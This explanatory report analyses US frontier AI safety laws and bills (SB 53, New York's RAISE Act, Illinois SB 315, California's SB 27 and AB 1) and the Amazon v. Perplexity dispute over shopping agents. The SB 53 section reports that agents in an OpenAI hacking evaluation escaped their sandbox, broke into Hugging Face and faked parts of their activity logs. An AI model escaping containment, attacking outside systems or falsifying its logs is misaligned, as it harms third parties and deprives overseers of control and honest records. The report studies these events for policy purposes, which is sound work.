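New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 covered developers spending at least $100 million on training and required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster, according to Lawfare. It would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended law largely follows SB 53. An earlier draft also required audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says lawmakers removed that requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

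Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the comparison below comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
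| Deadline for a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar, and higher for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

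Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before operating a frontier model there and to pay a share of the law's running costs.

The Illinois auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't tie the auditor's fee to the findings. It must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

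METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its process, not whether the models are safe. No other American AI law requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026), though the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license organisations to perform such audits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because their triggers match and developers sell nationwide. In practice, a developer will probably report every incident within 72 hours and prepare for an audit in 2028, wherever it is based.

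### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the computing threshold and instead use a company's spending to decide whether to regulate it. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

SB 1047 illustrates the doubts about using training compute as a threshold. The month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, and a smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

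They argue that a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities. A company can't avoid an R&D spending threshold by learning less about its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that many risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, as when a highly capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens works with a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes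 riskier through anything its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

SB 53 combines regulation of companies with regulation of models. A company's revenue helps determine whether it needs a framework, which has to cover matters such as internal governance. But the framework applies only to the company's frontier models, not its small ones. The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 1047 | SB 53's main duties | $1 billion research trigger |
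|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with no product yet | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $400 million | None | $2 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software giant with modest models | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient startup | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million | $20 million | $150 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

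The first row shows a weakness in SB 53. A well-funded lab that sells nothing could train one of the most capable models in the world and never have to write a framework. Research spending is a better trigger than revenue for such a lab.

Newsom's veto message anticipated the reply in the third row, and SB 53's findings concede it, saying that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Since the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, startups may soon be able to afford an ability that only the richest companies have today. SB 53 also doesn't cover someone who downloads a frontier model and strips out its safeguards, because a frontier developer must have used the 10^26 FLOP itself.

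Ball and Ramakrishnan defend the threshold on the grounds that only five to ten American firms currently build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that the rules should mainly help the public learn about new risks. This works as long as dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies, which gives governments some warning, but the rules would not cover a startup that reproduces those abilities two years later. A law could also let regulators designate particular companies below the threshold, as the European Commission can with models, or separate rules could cover those abilities.

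A spending threshold also has measurement problems. Accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips count as general-purpose AI research, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to classify some of them as something else. But tax authorities and auditors have long dealt with such questions, while almost nobody outside AI companies has experience counting training operations.

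### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's first effect was to change the status of those documents. The state could now enforce OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy voluntary, which suggests that a company has some choice about which of its promises become binding.

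The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

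OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

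The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If it brings the case, a court will first have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for violating the framework. It also has no rule for whose reading prevails when the framework is unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. The same rule would suit safety frameworks, because otherwise a developer can decide what its promise means on the day it releases the model.

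The reporting duty had its first real test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Three of the four definitions clearly didn't fit, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that caused harm, so a loss of control with no casualties no longer counted.

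The fourth definition, on deception, is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The state could still have concluded that the episode didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but that judgement about the model is hard to make without a report from the developer.

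Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, because the bill would have required developers to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The damage would not have had to reach $500 million first.

The public can't yet find out how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

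Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, but neither Mission Local nor KQED reports any penalty under SB 53. In November four nonprofits sued under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that private parties can use. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

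OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Darren Kimura, head of an AI control company, warned that the cost could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. The revenue threshold would exempt most of them for now, so his objection is mainly a reason not to lower the threshold. Bonta has since backed a bill to slow development itself, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

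The fullest review so far is a Carnegie Endowment report from November. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a "critical first step" whose purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation of models, make sure that the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also leave open some basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be. (One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

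Evidence from the first year suggests that SB 53 has led California to trust developers more than it verifies what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this, noting that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's officials mostly receive documents that the developer wrote, whereas an American meat inspector can take samples from the plant.

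### Following a weak framework perfectly

The main objection to SB 53, which better verification would not resolve, is that a developer can comply while promising very little. The statute lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could write that it tests for help with bioweapons "where appropriate" and that senior staff consider the results before release. It would be hard to prove that the developer had broken that framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's basic requirement as adopting a safety plan "of your choice" and being honest about it.

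Making frameworks legally binding may even weaken them. A company that promises ten specific tests and runs nine has committed a violation, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised only "suitable testing" and run three. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines.

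The law probably isn't the main cause. Even the smallest company that can be fined would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue per violation, and competition is a much stronger pressure. In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. SB 53 lets companies do this as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

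Publication limits how weak a framework can be. Journalists and rivals can compare the documents, and a company that deletes a safeguard has to explain why in public. A separate ban on misleading statements also bars it from describing its precautions as stronger than they are. These pressures have the most effect on companies that care about their reputation for safety and the least on those happy to be known for moving fast.

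Ordinary negligence law is a more important limit. SB 53 doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so complying with a weak framework is no defence if a court finds that a reasonable developer would have done more. Part of the duty of care in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, therefore still exists, but without the attorney general's special power to enforce it. The published frameworks may help plaintiffs, because a jury can compare what one developer did with what its competitors promised. But a negligence suit normally comes after the harm, too late to prevent a catastrophe.

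The Illinois audit doesn't solve this problem, because a developer with an undemanding framework should pass easily. Auditors can recommend corrections where a developer has deviated from its framework, but the audit has few consequences for a developer that has followed it.

The EU's rules show one way to set a minimum and still let developers write most of the standard. The AI Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a developer's own framework is only evidence that it has done so. The Code of Practice is more specific. It requires signatories to have security good enough to stop outside attackers other than states, and it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. California could add minimums of that kind to the ten subjects in SB 53, starting with the ones where developers already do roughly the same thing. Developers would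 lose some of the flexibility that Bailey values, and the state would have to keep the minimums up to date.

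## California's December 2026 bills: limits on development itself

On 7 December 2026 California lawmakers introduced two bills that would take some safety decisions away from AI developers. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and place outside evaluators in AI companies. SB 27 would let a state office cap the share of its computing power a company uses to build stronger models. Neither is law, and the legislative session only begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

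Both bills respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.

### AI that helps build its successor

Researchers at an AI company think up experiments, write and run the code, and study the results. AI now does part of this work. If the next model is better at it, the one after that should arrive sooner. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build, and each model makes research 50 per cent faster. The second would take eight months and the third a little over five, so the company would finish three models in about 25 months instead of 36.

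Whether the acceleration continues depends on what is holding research back. If the main shortage is skilled researchers, AI could remove it. But experiments need time on chips, however quickly someone thinks of them. If the main shortage is chips, progress will accelerate less, and a limit on computing will slow it more effectively.

A law also has to define recursive self-improvement, which is hard. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the target of SB 27 as AI systems that build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes it as AI that can improve itself without human intervention. The first description, read broadly, might cover any engineer who uses an AI tool to write training code. Under the second, a company could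 avoid the law by having one employee approve each experiment.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the company

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assemblymember who doubted in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that endorses both bills, the main changes would be to add embedded evaluators, strengthen enforcement, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The bill also has a section on emergency shutdown.

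The new threshold would match the EU's, so it would catch models like Llama 3.1 that fall below SB 53's line.

Some of this revives ideas California rejected. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Newsom has since become more receptive. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend what to do about embedded auditors, kill switches and mandatory independent checks (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Mowshowitz says the two bills carry out the agencies' recommendations and in places go further.

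California has passed two laws about AI auditors. One creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors, and the other requires people who audit AI to register, starting in 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. AB 1 would create demand for auditors.

An embedded evaluator could do more than the annual auditor that Illinois will require. The auditor mostly reads records of decisions the company has already made. An evaluator working inside the company can see test results as they arrive and ask why a team skipped a step while there is still time to change the plan.

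It matters who employs these people, because an evaluator whose employer depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent auditors, while Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) calls them state evaluators.

### SB 27: a say in how companies use their chips

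SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is by State Senator Josh Becker. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, sponsors from outside the legislature usually help write and promote a bill. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

Each lab would publish a monthly report on how it uses its computing power, and independent evaluators would verify the report. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the report would break down computing use into reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

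The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, would gain several powers over development:

- capping the computing that goes into frontier research
- restricting the use of AI to automate AI research
- requiring a minimum share of computing for reducing risk
- delaying a new model's use inside the company that built it.

Accounts of the bill differ on when these limits would start. One Focal News report says companies would face a cap and a waiting period that the office would review every quarter. The other says the office would step in only if AI were advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. Data Governance Signal adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

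SB 53 already makes large developers summarise the risks from models they use internally, but it doesn't limit that use. SB 27 could limit it, even before there is an output, a finished model or a customer. Compliance with a 30 per cent cap would depend only on the share of its chips a company gave to research, so a company could break the law at 31 per cent when everything it built was harmless, or comply at 29 per cent while building something very dangerous.

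Prescriptive process rules like this one are a poor fit for a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. The quarterly review would help if the office has staff who can judge where to set the limits.

### A fixed share of a growing total

Suppose a company has a million equally fast chips, uses 60 per cent of them for research, and doubles its number of chips every year. The state then caps research at 30 per cent of the company's chips. These figures are invented.

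| | Total chips | Research with no cap (60%) | Research under a 30% cap | Share that keeps research at 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 million | 600,000 | 300,000 | 60% |
| After one year | 2 million | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 30% |
| After two years | 4 million | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 15% |
| After three years | 8 million | 4.8 million | 2.4 million | 7.5% |

The cap halves the company's research computing in every row, but the company stays only one year behind where it would have been without the cap. If its total computing tripled every year, it would be less than eight months behind. To hold research at 600,000 chips, the office would have to lower the cap every quarter, from 60 per cent to about 50, 42, 36 and then 30 in the first year, and companies would fight each cut.

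Even a constant number of chips achieves more over time, because better algorithms need less computing. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, 600,000 chips could do as much after one year as 1.7 million could at the start. A cap would also slow the research that produces these improvements, but probably wouldn't stop it.

The cap would also do little to limit the AI agents that carry out research. If the company ran 10,000 agents on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, they would need 10^17 operations a second, at two operations per parameter per token. About 250 chips could supply that at 400 trillion operations a second each. Even if reading files and inefficiency raised the computation needed 40-fold, the agents would use only 1 per cent of the company's million chips. The experiments they run would use far more, so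 the cap works mainly by limiting experiments. To limit the agents, the office would need to use its separate power over automated research.

The waiting period before internal use looks like the better designed of the two limits, partly because it doesn't weaken as the company buys more chips. If each generation of models takes six months to build and the company must wait two months before using a new one for research, it gets three generations in two years instead of four. If a generation took only two months, the same wait would halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. But the wait slows a company most when it is moving fastest, and it gives evaluators time to test a model before it helps build the next one.

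### The evidence for slowing down

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

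METR had access to internal data, so this is better evidence than a company's own account or an outsider's guess. But it covers one company and tasks where success is easy to define, whereas much of research is deciding what is worth trying. A single doubling is also far short of a runaway process. Somebody would have to repeat the measurement to tell a one-off gain from continuing acceleration. AB 1's evaluators would be better placed to do that, because SB 27's monthly reports would show what goes into research, not how fast models improve.

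Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and SB 27 would have a similar problem, because its published reports could show rivals when a company was shifting its chips to a big new model. METR also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, which is an argument for independent verification.

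The bills' supporters also argue that companies can't slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said companies largely neglect basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind, White reports. A limit on all five labs would ease the competitive pressure among them, but not the pressure from competitors abroad. Bonta presents the bill as a response to the problems behind his November lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company lost control of models during testing.

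Some developers have already given evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

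These arrangements make it hard to argue that embedded evaluators are impractical. There is still a case for a law, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement after a critical report, and the companies that most need an evaluator are the least likely to invite one. Finding enough evaluators may be harder than getting companies to admit them. METR is already working inside both companies, and SB 27 would require someone to check five labs every month. Becker said the cost was still undecided.

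### Moving away, and moving the numbers

One objection is that companies will leave California. Moving researchers is expensive, but a company can put its chips almost anywhere, so a cap that counted only chips in California would achieve little. To work, SB 27 would have to count a company's computing wherever it happens, so one state would be setting research policy for the whole country.

The Constitution might allow California to cap AI experiments run in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. But a cap on experiments in a Texan data centre isn't tied to any sale in California, so a company challenging it would have a stronger case than the pork producers did. Making the cap a condition of selling AI services in California would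 make it more like the pork law, but it wouldn't cover a lab that sells nothing.

Bonta answers that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and says he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. Congress could still override the state. The House draft from June would suspend state laws on AI development, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. More recent federal proposals are more favorable to California. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would displace stronger state laws.

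Companies could also comply on paper by reclassifying their work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests both reduces risk and improves the product, so a company could put it in either category. Two labs could rent each other's models for research and each record the work as serving a customer. Independent evaluators could catch the crudest tricks, but only if the law or the emergency services office first defined each category.

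A company could evade a fractional cap without false accounting by adding computing for customers. If it used 45 of its 100 units for research, it could meet a 30 per cent cap by adding 50 units for customers, because 45 is 30 per cent of 150. A research lab with no customers couldn't do this and would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about fractional caps. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would remove this problem, but the state would have to set either a separate limit for each company or a single limit for companies of very different sizes.

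Some critics will call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading labs, which would be worse off. He seems right about the cap, since a sixth lab not covered by the law could keep using all its chips for research. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed one or both bills, but they were speaking for themselves.

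A more basic objection is that slower development isn't necessarily safer. A model delayed by a year can be just as dangerous, and a company could spend its compulsory safety share on work from which it learns nothing. Becker argues that AI's capabilities are "outpacing our ability to control it", so a delay helps if researchers use the time to catch up. SB 27 can't guarantee that they will. The bill would be more convincing if the office had to relax the limits when a developer met specific safety tests, although that would bring back all the difficulties of testing.

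KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that goes further by including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium has no percentages to manipulate, but it depends even more on the definition of self-improvement.

Any of these bills may also take effect too late. According to Moses, California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and starting sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote or some emergency measure. A bill passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and says he supports SB 27 because of this urgency, despite worrying that the state might implement it badly.

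## Amazon v. Perplexity: who answers for what an agent does

California's December bills would regulate AI inside the companies that build it, whereas Amazon's lawsuit against the startup Perplexity concerns an AI agent that people already use to shop. Amazon wanted to keep the agent off its site, even though customers wanted it to shop for them there.

### How Comet shops

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's 2026 appeals court opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant works. If a user asks it to buy a kettle, it takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*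 notes that the Assistant can enter an account only after the customer has logged in and handed over the task.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to each website. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same label as Google Chrome (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*), so Amazon could not distinguish the agent from a human customer in order to block it.

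On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November. It had launched its own AI agents that year, so it has both a commercial and a security reason to keep a rival's agent out.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

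On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She had earlier called it a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggested that the customers' permission was not enough. Power ran a website that combined people's social media contacts, and it had messages sent through Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

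The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and the order never took effect.

On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without anyone concluding that Apple has visited Amazon. Perplexity also argued that software has no intentions of its own, so any intention belongs to the user. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. The Assistant works autonomously under directions from Perplexity's servers, so in Amazon's view its acts are Perplexity's. The publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief for Amazon, while the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supported Perplexity.

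On 4 August three judges sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" covers people and companies. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so they had to decide who had used it to access Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user had, not Perplexity. They relied on a digital rights group's statement, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), that only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

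The hacking law is also mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning against liability. Perplexity's customers might also be guilty of helping if the company was breaking in, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who use a browser to shop.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Its expert gave only one example of a security risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

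The reasoning depends heavily on which computer contacts Amazon. If a provider ran the same browser on its own servers, the customer would give the same order and receive the same kettle, but the provider's machine would be the one entering Amazon's. It is odd for the answer to depend on where the browser runs. The judges left open whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself gains entry, so another case might be decided differently.

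How much the user decided also matters. Someone who tells an agent to buy a particular kettle on Amazon has chosen to visit Amazon. If the user only asks the agent to keep the kitchen stocked, they may not know that it went there, and it is less natural to say that they accessed the site.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, in comments on the same post, asked what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones who access the site. He sees a difficult trade-off, because website owners need the power to exclude hostile visitors but will also overuse it.

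### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). This could matter a lot because the ruling depended on what those servers do and applied only to the evidence then before the court.

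So far the courts have decided only whether to stop the Assistant before a trial. They have not finally decided whether Perplexity broke the hacking laws, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether the company could be liable in tort.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, which customers accept. Those terms are easier to enforce against customers than against Perplexity, because Amazon would normally have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly induced customers to break them. Suing customers would be bad for business, though Amazon could close their accounts.

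Amazon has also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

### Permission as the test

None of the three main targets for AI law would settle this dispute. The Assistant wrote nothing unlawful. No law bans models that can use a shop's website, and most people who install a shopping agent want that ability. Perplexity could have written and fully followed a perfect safety framework and still been sued.

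A test before release also couldn't settle whether an agent's act is lawful, because that depends on whether somebody authorised it. A click that is lawful with permission may be unlawful without it, and a shop can withdraw permission overnight without any change to the model.

An agent that shops needs permission from both the customer and the shop. Hacking law deals mainly with permission to enter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was entitled to use a database didn't break federal hacking law by searching it for a bribe. The Court asked whether the gates to the system were "up or down". That test can't resolve a complaint that an agent bought the wrong thing when it was allowed into the account.

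Checking whether a shop permits agents is simple if they identify themselves. A law could require this, and websites could then state in machine-readable form whether they allow agents. China's industry ministry is promoting a similar consent system for phone apps. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

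The objection to a duty to identify agents is that a dominant shop with its own agent could refuse all the others. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". The duty would therefore work best alongside limits on a shop's reasons for refusing agents, which competition law might supply.

The customer's permission is harder to check because it depends on what a person meant by a short instruction. Courts have some experience with this, since businesses have acted through machines for decades.

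### Chatbots and contracts

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and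 hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree with it on such simple facts.

American contract law has had a rule for automated deals since 1999, when a national body of lawyers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knows about it. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person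 to be bound", and it doesn't explain when an action meets that condition.

These rules suit a program that restocks a warehouse whenever supplies fall below 100 boxes, because somebody chose the number. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange reversed the deals, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software. It could do this because the program followed fixed rules. But nobody at an AI company decides in advance which kettle a language model will pick, so there may be no relevant state of mind to find.

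### An agent that isn't a person

The word "agent" suggests another body of law, the American common law of agency, under which an estate agent or a company's buyer can bind the person they act for, known as the principal. Agency requires two persons who both consent to it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, says in its commentary that a computer program can't be an agent and is merely an instrument of whoever uses it.

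This matters most when something goes wrong. A human agent who ignores instructions can be liable to the principal for disobeying, and to the shop for claiming authority they didn't have. Software has no money and can't be sued, so treating it as an agent in the legal sense would put part of the loss on a party that can't pay. Perplexity is a legal person and could in principle be the customer's agent, with the Assistant as its tool, but a customer would have to show that the company had agreed to act for them.

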